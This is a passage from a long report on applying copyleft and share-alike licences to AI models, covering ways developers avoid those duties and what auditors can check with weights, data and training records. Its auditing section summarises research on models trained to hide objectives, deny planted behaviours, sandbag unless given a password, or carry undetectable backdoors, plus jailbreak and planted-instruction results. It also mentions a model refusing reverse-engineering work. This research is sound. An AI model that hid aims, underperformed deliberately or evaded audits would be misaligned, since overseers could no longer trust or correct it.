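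| (b) Sells access to the fine-tuned model | Nothing | Weights and other source material, to customers | The same, plus the software that runs the service, to everyone | The same as in (a) |
| (c) Uses the fine-tuned model only internally | Nothing | Nothing to outsiders | Nothing | The same as in (a), if anyone finds out |
| Sells access to the original model without fine-tuning it | Nothing | Nothing | The original model and the software that runs the service, to everyone | Nothing, because the company trained nothing |

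The AGPL makes the biggest difference in case (b), where the GPL would let the company avoid releasing the weights by hosting the model. Under the AGPL, any clinic that subscribed could obtain the weights, test them on its own computers and pass them to an auditor.

But if a court held that the clinic notes are part of the model's source, privacy law might prevent the company from handing them over. The company could not then satisfy the AGPL while selling access, and would be safest keeping the model for its own staff. The stricter licence would then leave outsiders with less than they have under the GPL, since at present they can at least query the model.

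The statute's duties look broadest as written, but they depend on enforcement. Customers can complain to the authorities about a hosted model, but people outside the company may not know about a model that only its employees use.

### Models that developers use only in-house

Leading AI developers have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and their staff use these models to write code and conduct research. The GPL, the AGPL and the SSPL do not restrict this. Free-software advocates regard private modification as one of the freedoms their licences protect, so they are unlikely to see this as a loophole.

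The Reciprocal Public License, which the Open Source Initiative has approved, goes further by requiring organisations to publish their modifications even if they use the program only internally. It exempts research and personal use, so an AI developer could try to describe much of its early work with a new model as research. The Free Software Foundation considers the licence non-free, partly because of the publication requirement, and few projects use it.

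Existing laws only partly cover internal use. The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on general-purpose models when a provider places them on the EU market, including by offering access through an API. The Act's introductory text excludes a provider's own model if the provider uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The veterinary company would fall far below that threshold in all three cases.

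California has dealt with in-house models more directly. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal use. The developer writes the summaries, which are confidential and give officials no access to the model itself.

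## Avoiding, rewriting and distilling share-alike material

Developers who do give out copies can avoid share-alike terms in other ways. They can leave the material out, make the released source risky to pass on or impossible to install, write a substitute, or train on the material indirectly through another model. Companies used most of these methods on copyleft software long before chatbots existed, and AI has since made substitutes much cheaper to write.

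### Doing without copyleft software

Google's *AGPL Policy* forbids the company's engineers to use AGPL code. Google argues that any product that depends on such code could fall under the licence, and that its programs are too closely integrated to contain the effect. In *The falsehoods of anti-AGPL propaganda*, DeVault disputes Google's example of a mapping service that stores its data in PostGIS, a geographic database. DeVault argues that if PostGIS were under the AGPL, Google would have to share its changes to PostGIS but not the source code of Google Maps.

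DeVault's reading fits the licence better, but Google had little reason to test it. Chris DiBona, who ran Google's open-source office, told The Register (2011) that the ban was "really about saving engineering time", and that Google already had its own software for much of what AGPL programs did. Yahoo's *The AGPL license* also bars the code by default, with a few exceptions. Google is less strict about other copyleft packages, but engineers whose changes must stay secret have to keep the package out of software Google distributes.

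Companies without a substitute have sometimes paid for one. Rob Landley, the BusyBox developer who turned against the lawsuits, wrote Toybox, which does much the same job as BusyBox under a permissive licence. Google adopted it for Android in 2015. When the GCC compiler moved to version 3 of the GPL in 2007, Apple stopped taking new versions and invested in Clang, a permissively licensed compiler. Replacing GCC took Apple years of work by expert engineers. Apple also kept shipping an old release of the Bash command shell, from the last series under version 2 of the GPL, and in 2019 made the permissively licensed Zsh the default.

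### Training without share-alike text and code

Leaving copyleft code out of a training set is much easier than replacing a compiler, but few developers did so at first. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023), in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models*, looked at popular code models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude it. They still trained on answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, which are under Creative Commons share-alike licences.

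In 2022 the research collaboration BigCode published The Stack, 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code that any developer could download. BigCode initially included code under some licences with weaker copyleft conditions, such as the Lesser GPL, but removed it in the next version. Its researchers trained small models on the permissive Python code and matched published results on two standard programming tests. The second edition, from 2024, still leaves out copyleft files but includes files with no licence, even though the programmers who wrote them gave nobody permission to copy them.

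A developer that avoids share-alike material might lose about 5% of its training mix, judging by Meta's account of its first LLaMA model, from 2023. Wikipedia and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, both share-alike, each supplied 2% of that model's mix, and GitHub supplied 4.5%. In a 2015 survey by GitHub, about a quarter of the projects with a recognised licence used one from the GPL family. If the same proportion held for LLaMA's code, copyleft code made up about 1% of the mix. This estimate leaves out share-alike pages elsewhere on the web, and the survey counted projects, not the amount of code in them.

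Share-alike material is probably worth more than its size suggests. Wikipedia was only 0.6% of the text OpenAI collected for GPT-3, but OpenAI sampled it more heavily, so it made up 3% of the text used in training. Leaving out share-alike material would hurt a coding model more, because the Linux kernel, GCC and much other low-level software are under the GPL.

Copyright does not protect facts, so a developer can get the facts in Wikipedia from textbooks, journals and licensed encyclopedias instead. Wikipedia's breadth is harder to match, particularly in languages with little other edited text online. Even xAI, with its enormous computing resources, found it convenient to copy from Wikipedia. When it launched Grokipedia, its AI-generated rival encyclopedia, in October 2025, many articles carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia under its share-alike licence.

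Filters also miss a lot. Removing wikipedia.org from a web crawl leaves in the mirrors, translations and long quotations on other sites. Filtering by licence depends on accurate labels, but 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence tag. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traces 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and describes how material with no declared licence acquires one further down the chain and how one type of licence replaces another. A careful developer could therefore train on share-alike text by accident, and the text's author would still have to prove that it was used.

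### Contracts and locked hardware

A company can also comply with copyleft while discouraging recipients from sharing what they get. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux to businesses, stopped making that version's full source code public in June 2023. Customers still receive it, as the GPL requires. But Red Hat's customer agreements treat republishing it as a breach, so a customer who does so risks losing the subscription and future updates. The GPL forbids distributors from imposing further restrictions on recipients' rights, but Red Hat's defenders argue that customers remain free to share the code they have, and that the GPL doesn't oblige a company to keep serving them.

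The free systems that had copied Red Hat's product adapted. AlmaLinux stopped promising an exact copy, and Rocky Linux found other sources, including software images that Red Hat still published openly.

An AI company could use the same kind of contract. If it refused to sell its next model to any veterinary clinic that had passed the current weights to an auditor, few clinics would share them. The threat would be stronger than Red Hat's because models go out of date quickly.

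Hardware can have a similar effect. TiVo's video recorders ran Linux, and TiVo published its changes, but the recorders ran only software that TiVo had signed. The drafters of version 3 of the GPL added its installation rule with TiVo in mind. The judge in the Vizio case found no equivalent duty in version 2.

Phones and cars increasingly run small AI models, and a manufacturer could publish a model's weights but lock the device so that it accepts only signed files. This would seriously limit an owner who wants to remove a bias or an unwanted feature, but it matters less to an auditor, who can test the weights on another computer. Signatures could even help an auditor confirm that the device runs exactly the published file, if the auditor can see what the device checks.

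### Rewriting copyleft code with AI

Chardet is a Python library that guesses the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the Lesser GPL, and Dan Blanchard has handled its releases since 2012. Blanchard wanted it in Python's standard library, which does not accept code under that licence. On 2 March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a new implementation written with Anthropic's Claude, under the permissive MIT licence. It kept the same name and programming interface.

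Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because they knew the original code well. Companies usually avoid this problem with a clean-room process, in which one team writes a specification from the original and another team, which has never seen the original, writes the new program. Blanchard admitted that he had not kept the two roles apart, but argued that the result was still independent. JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarised code, found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

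Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, adds two complications. Claude consulted one file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties, and Claude's training data very likely included chardet. Corbet points out that translating chardet into the programming language Lisp would give a low similarity score, though most people would call the result derived.

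Fontana, who also helped write version 3 of the Lesser GPL, still saw no basis for applying the old licence, because nobody had identified protected material from the old code in the new version. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks this is probably right. Pilgrim would have to show what protected material had survived, much as Hellwig had to in the VMware case. No court has considered the question.

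Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which Landley wrote for Toybox and which has no conditions, to avoid the question of whether AI-generated code has any copyright. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that only a natural person can be an author, with Britain and Ireland as outliers. The question affects copyleft much more than permissive licensing, because a developer who wants AI-written code to stay under the GPL may have no right to insist on it, while an owner who sets no conditions loses almost nothing if copyright does not apply.

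Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested the kind of evidence Blanchard offered. They gave coding agents the source code of six copyleft Python projects and had them rewrite it, then fix the result until it passed a set of behaviour tests. Nobody edited the code by hand. In 15 runs on one project, every rewrite eventually passed, and the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes.

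The researchers then ran 54 rewrites across all six projects, asking for a completely new structure. Although the agents could see the original code, 42 of the rewrites scored below 25% similarity, and 34 of those also passed the tests. Three identical runs on one project scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%, so somebody who wants a low score can run the agent several times and publish the lowest-scoring version. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the original code, so passing them did not prove that a rewrite was a full replacement.

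Better detectors might not solve this. In *Launder-Bench* (Hu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), an agent turned each original program into specifications and then rebuilt it without access to the source. The best detector that could handle the whole benchmark scored 0.66 at telling related programs from unrelated ones, where guessing scores 0.5. It ranked the true original first among 20 candidates 22% of the time. In just 1% of cases, it also rated the rebuilt program as closer to the original than independent programs in the same field were.

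404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* describes Malus, a satirical but working service that rewrites a program for a fee so that users can ignore its licence. Meeker doubts that companies will do this often just to avoid copyleft, because they would have to maintain the new version and persuade people to trust it. The maintenance argument is weaker now that agents can do some of that work. Hatta regards chardet as the first prominent case in which removing copyleft by rewriting was technically and economically feasible, whatever the courts decide.

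Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's own chips, announced that it would replace the permissive MIT licence with the share-alike GPL. According to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), this was partly because others had used AI to rewrite its unfinished code and hide where it came from. The GPL gives the project a claim against rewrites in which its code is still recognisable, but probably not against more thorough ones.

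### Rebuilding source code that was never released

People can also use AI to reconstruct source code that a company has withheld. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026) reports that hobbyists now use AI to rebuild commercial games' source code from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026), the task suits AI agents because a computer can automatically check the result against the original.

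People can also copy what a program does without recovering its code. The developer Brandon Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5 to build open-source replacements for seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) reports that Thomas describes them as clean-room work from public specifications and observation, but says it is unclear how much Claude did alone. Thomas calls the programs very early versions, so Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) is premature in concluding that copyright in commercial software is effectively moot.

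This help depends partly on what AI companies allow their models to do. Walled Culture also quotes reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had begun refusing reverse-engineering tasks in late October, while an older Claude model still accepted them. Users who are refused can turn to open-weight models.

For software on people's own devices, AI probably helps users more by recovering source code than it hurts them by weakening copyleft. A television owner who could rebuild working source from the firmware would not need to wait eight years for a court, though publishing the result could still infringe the manufacturer's copyright. Users of hosted software fare much worse, because a company can rewrite a copyleft program and run it on a server, where outsiders have no copy from which to rebuild the source. Most leading AI models are hosted. Even with a downloadable model, an agent might recover the code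 that runs it but not its training data or training code.

### From one model to another

Distillation lets a developer train a model on information from share-alike text without using the text directly. Suppose company A trains a model on a Wikipedia article about a lighthouse, and company B trains a second model on the first model's answers.

1. A copies the article and trains on it, which does not trigger the share-alike duty by itself.
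2. A's model answers questions about the lighthouse in new words. Those answers repeat only facts, so they carry no duty. If the model recites a whole paragraph, the duty may apply to that paragraph.
3. B collects two million answers and trains on them. B has never seen the article and may not know that it exists.
4. B publishes its model on its own terms. Wikipedia's editors would have to show that it contains their wording, but B's model mostly learned from paraphrases.

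The share-alike duty ends at step 2, which keeps the article's facts but not its wording. A contract could extend the duty beyond that step, as in Szkalej and Senftleben's proposal for share-alike terms on output, but only to people who accepted the contract.

The developer of Remind, a calendar program under the GPL, added a notice saying that anyone who trained a model on the code had to release all the model's output under the GPL. Fontana, posting as rfontana (2026), in *Is it free software?*, thought this was probably a different licence from the GPL and questioned whether it still counted as free. The developer then changed the notice to say that the GPL applies to the model if it is a derived work and fair use does not cover it. Fontana thought this seemed acceptable, but it gives the developer nothing beyond what copyright law already provides.

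A company can attach a condition to a model's output, as Meta did in its licence for Llama 3.1. Anyone who uses the model's output to train another model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. This requirement burdens the other developer much less than having to publish weights would.

A developer could do something similar with synthetic data, without a second company. In 2024 Pratyush Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in styles that included Wikipedia's, and found that adding the rewritten pages made training about three times faster. A developer could paraphrase Wikipedia itself the same way. OpenAI counted about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia for GPT-3. If the total is now twice that, a small model that costs $1 per million output tokens could paraphrase all of it for about $6,000. A close paraphrase might still be an adaptation, as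 a translation is, but the developer would not have to share it with anyone.

An auditor of B's model might still need to examine A's. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences by training on its output, even when that output is only lists of numbers, as long as both models started from the same weights. Faults could spread in the same way even if no licence connects the two models.

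American developers have had trouble enforcing a simpler rule, a ban on customers using their models' output to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, and that people disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers catch up.

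The American companies had terms of service, records of every query and their government's support, but Wikipedia's editors would have none of these against a company that distilled somebody else's model. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba also publish the weights of many of their models, so if the accusations are right, breaking the terms gave outside researchers more to examine than obeying them would have.

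### What each route costs

Many developers don't need any of these routes. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* observed in 2024 that many were ignoring the licences on training data and relying on copyright exceptions, which costs nothing unless a court rules against them. The table ranks the alternatives from cheapest to most expensive, but the order is approximate because the cost of distillation in particular depends on how much the developer wants to learn.

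| Route | Cost to the developer | Rule that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising customers who pass on the release | A clause in a contract | Release to the public, or a ban on penalties |
| Locking the device | A signing system, which many manufacturers already have | A duty to supply installation information, as in version 3 of the GPL |
| Rewriting a copyleft program | Often under an hour of agent time, then maintenance | A duty to keep records of the rewrite and produce them in a dispute |
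| Leaving out share-alike material | Perhaps 5% of a general training mix, and more for a coding model | A statute that applies whatever the model was trained on |
| Distilling another model | From a few thousand dollars for paraphrases to millions of queries for a leading model's abilities | A duty on the finished model, whatever its sources |
| Replacing Wikipedia with new human writing | Licence fees or years of work | The same statute as for leaving material out |

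Drafters could deal with contracts and locked devices in the licence itself. Requiring records would help in cases of rewriting, since Moumoula and colleagues found that only the session record showed whether an agent had seen the original. But a company that rewrote a program well enough to escape copyright would also escape the licence's duty to keep records, so that duty too would need a statute.

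A legislature could reach developers who leave out the licensed material by requiring anyone who trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power to release it, whatever data they used. Distillation would weaken this rule as well, because a company can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and stay below the threshold.

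## What outsiders can check with weights, data and code

Even if a share-alike duty made a developer publish a model it would otherwise have kept private, auditors would still need to learn something useful from it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of whether auditors can do this. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause.

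The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like. The researchers trained the language model on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. The model also exploited mistakes it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

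Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke unusual answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can often name.

The exercise had only four teams, and the three successful ones received both weights and data, so it is unclear how much each kind of access contributed. The training data also included documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit, and real training data would seldom contain such direct clues. Later experiments separate the two kinds of access better. The table roughly summarizes which questions an auditor could answer with each kind of release.

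| Audit question | Weights alone | Weights and training data | Full record of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do, and what does it refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it hide an ability or an aim? | Sometimes | More often | More often |
| Did the developer train on a particular text? | Rarely | Yes, if the data is complete | Yes |
| Which data caused a fault? | No | Searching suggests candidates | Retraining can test the candidates |
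| Is the developer's account of the training true? | No | No | Yes, if others can repeat the training exactly |
| Does the company's own service behave the same way? | No | No | No |
| Who approved the release, and on what evidence? | No | No | Only if the record covers decisions |

### Weights alone

Someone who has the weights has white-box access to the model, and the developer cannot monitor their use or revoke their access. But they cannot read the model as Jann Horn read Samsung's kernel code, because weights are numbers with no names or comments to explain them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot launched in October 2026, has 3 trillion weights (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Auditors can still learn a lot from testing a model they cannot read, so Hatta goes too far in concluding that the only way to audit a model of that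 size is to verify how the developer built it.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit, but few experiments at the time had compared auditors with different access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

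With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the model continued as raw text, outside the usual conversation format. Two similar tools scored 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the model write the user's next message, and the other supplied the first words of the model's answer.

Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the others they made little difference or lowered it. One of them, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models report faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

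Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. A company can still easily withhold the access these tools need, which weakens what seems to be evidence against Casper and colleagues. A typical chatbot does not let customers make the model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation, but anyone with the weights can do both. For this kind of audit, the main benefit of open weights so far has been the freedom to query the model in unusual ways.

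The benchmark is limited evidence about real models. The researchers planted each behaviour through brief further training, and behaviours planted this way tend to leave clearer traces than faults that develop over a whole training run. Results also varied widely with the method of planting. Average success was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator, often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a stronger model might make better use of the internal tools.

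White-box methods have done better on narrower questions. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by adjusting the model's internal representation of a concept and seeing whether its predictions change. The method often indicated substantial bias where tests that only changed the wording of the input found little. A different set of input changes then confirmed the bias.

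The ability to train a model further may be the most valuable thing that weights provide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that do worse on tests than they could, which might make them seem too weak to be dangerous. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. It gave the other three models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A blue team of three or four people then had to decide which models were underperforming.

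In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, it could also train the models, with a limit of 80 person-hours, and it classified two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing would do on average.

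The training worked much better than the score suggests. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full ability of both underperforming models. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This uncertainty matters less for a model that anyone can download. People who want to misuse it can train it too, so an auditor mainly needs to know what it can do after training. Whether it was holding back beforehand matters more for judging the developer's honesty.

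Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team, and the red team deliberately built the models to deceive it. Faults that arise by accident may be easier to find.

Some deliberate faults are much harder to find. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor, a secret way of changing a model's output, even from someone who has the entire model and its training data. Their proof covers certain simple models that begin with a layer of random numbers. The developer replaces those numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern without a secret key, someone would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. With the key, the developer can make a tiny change to almost any input and get the answer they want.

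Nobody has proved the same for large language models trained in the usual way, and ordinary faults are not designed to be undetectable. Still, the result means that an auditor who inspects a model's weights and finds no faults cannot certify that the model has none.

Running a large model also costs money, though much less than training one. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up 3 terabytes and need 22 Nvidia H200 chips to hold it in memory. At $3 per chip per hour, an auditor would pay $66 an hour, or about $11,000 a week. A university department could afford that, but most volunteers who write share-alike material could not.

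### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

Evaluators who can download a model do not need its developer's permission to test it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has repeatedly examined Chinese ones, and in September 2025 it reported on three from DeepSeek. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task.

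In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's claims about its V4 Pro model by running it on rented H200 and B200 chips with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a set of difficult science questions to check that it had set the model up properly. DeepSeek's results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's put it about eight months behind the best.

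The difference came from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to the leading American models. On CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, which makes it less likely that it picked them to get a particular outcome. Keeping the questions private also prevents them from leaking into the training data, where a model may have seen the answers to public questions.

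CAISI still has an interest in the outcome. The press release for its 2025 report quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Open weights partly compensate for this, because a laboratory in Beijing or Geneva can download the same model and repeat the public tests, although only the government and its partners can repeat the private ones.

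Weights do not help outside testers if they are published too late. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it between those dates. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

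The two institutes found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes published these findings on 23 July, four days before the planned release, which left little time to act on them. Moonshot again launched the hosted model first with Kimi K3.1 Pro, promising the weights for 4 November, 12 days later.

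Open weights also change what a test of safeguards can show. To measure the full ability of the American models, the institutes had the companies' system-level safeguards switched off, which an outsider cannot do alone. With an open-weight model, any user can remove these safeguards. In July 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it appeared to resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI noted that people who run the model on their own computers can circumvent its safeguards, however well they work.

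### Weights together with training data

Auditors can use training data to look for the source of a model's faults, and sometimes to find faults that nobody had noticed in the model. LAION-5B, for example, was a public list of nearly six billion image links and captions that Stability AI drew on to train its image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse images in the list and confirmed more than a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Outsiders could check the list only because it was public, though publication also made the links available to people looking for such images.

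*What Carries Forward* (2026) cites audits of published text collections that found test questions mixed into the training text, poor-quality material in some languages, and filters that removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority groups. Someone with only the weights might notice that a model handles a dialect badly. With the data, they could also find that the developer's filter had removed most of the text in that dialect.

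OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute for AI's search tool, connects a particular answer to the data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the institute's OLMo models, the largest of which had trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

1. The institute sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so that a computer can look up a phrase as if in a dictionary.
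2. When the model answers a question, the tool finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training text.
3. It keeps the passages least likely to match by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation.

OLMoTrace searches OLMo's training data for passages that match its answers word for word, which takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. When OLMo said that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, users could see training documents containing the same words and open the original web pages. When OLMo correctly solved a competition problem, the tool found one of the calculations from its solution in the training data.

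Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on the largest OLMo model's responses to moral questions in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the words that did match, 86% were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision. The matches therefore revealed very little about why the model reached one verdict rather than another.

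Small changes to the wording can also defeat the tool. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool still did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. A programmer trying to trace a GPL routine would often face this problem, because a model can easily reproduce a routine with new names.

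OLMoTrace needs the complete training text, but the Open Source AI Definition requires only a description of the data. A company could run the same tool on private data and show users only the matches. Users would have to trust that the company had indexed everything.

Outsiders can also use training data to find planted faults. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that checking samples of the training data flagged planted examples that questioning the finished model had missed.

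Reading the data is much less useful for predicting accidental faults, because harmless-looking material can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, it emerged that training data meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built 6,575 small datasets with such side effects for *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). They showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading AI model scored 86% on the same datasets.

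Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with hidden effects, so ordinary training data may be easier to judge. But each of their datasets had only about 150 examples, few enough for a person to read them all. An auditor with 4.6 trillion tokens has to rely on software and can read only a tiny sample. The 86% score suggests AI auditors could make published data much more useful than it was when humans had to read it.

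### Repeating the training

A search can suggest which data caused a fault, but testing the suggestion requires retraining the model without that data. In 2023 Stella Biderman and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI made this easier with Pythia, a family of models. They published 154 saved stages of each model and the exact order of its training data. To study gender bias, they repeated the last part of the training from a saved stage, with masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The resulting models showed less stereotyping on a standard test. An auditor with only the finished weights could have measured the bias but not run this experiment.

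Most auditors cannot afford to repeat a whole training run. Meta reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which would cost more than $60 million at $2 an hour. A repeated run would also produce a slightly different model, so it could not prove that Meta had described the training accurately.

The differences arise because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the total to 1,000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more digits than this, but they split long sums into parts, and different chips add the parts in different orders, which produces tiny differences that add up over a training run.

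*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that avoids this problem. The authors' company, Gensyn, wrote software that performs every calculation in a fixed order and draws random numbers the same way on every type of machine. Gensyn published the model, the full training data, the code, a copy of the model saved every 100 steps, and a digital fingerprint of the model's state at every step. Anyone can rerun a step on one ordinary computer and see whether the fingerprint matches. If many people each check some of the steps, together they can confirm that the published data and code produced the published weights.

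Exact replay would show whether a developer that published a clean dataset had also trained on something else. Other open releases leave this uncertain. Earlier methods of checking give only a probability, and a few hundred documents among billions can be enough to plant a backdoor. With exact replay, an undisclosed document would change the fingerprint. Replay should also expose the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, provided the random numbers came from a published procedure the developer could not tamper with.

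The guarantee takes a lot of extra computing. Training took about 28 days on 48 chips, roughly 32,000 chip-hours, which is about five times as long as it would have taken with ordinary optimised software. OPEN-1B has only 1.6 billion weights and trained on about a tenth as much text as a comparable OLMo model, which beats it on standard tests. Checking every step would take about as much computing as the training itself. If volunteers checked only half the steps, a developer who had tampered with one would have an even chance of going undetected. Gensyn also describes the software for exact arithmetic as proprietary, which is awkward to depend on for people who don't want to take a developer's word.

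Even a perfect replay shows only what the developer did, not what people at the company knew or why they went ahead. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording approvals for large training runs, exceptions that allowed particular data sources, and decisions about which versions to release. Someone investigating a harmful model would want these records, but none of the share-alike proposals covers them, because people can rebuild or modify a model without them.

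### The published model and the company's service

A model's published weights may differ from those the company's service uses. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and it came second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and not published its weights. When LMArena tested the published version, it came 32nd. An auditor who downloaded Maverick would have examined a different model from the one that ranked second.

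Filters create a similar gap. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin to answer questions about Chinese politics and then delete the answers. The deletions evidently came from a separate filter that was not part of the weights DeepSeek had published. Researchers who ran the weights themselves could study the model's own evasions but not the filter's. Published weights also don't include a company's standing instructions to the model, and a change to such instructions set off Grok's remarks about South Africa.

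*If open source is to win, it must go public* notes that researchers who test models through a company's interface often cannot tell which version they are using or whether it matches the public service. Published weights let outsiders check part of this. The test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used to catch hosts altering Llama models would also work on a developer's own service, though it would not show why the service differed from the published weights.

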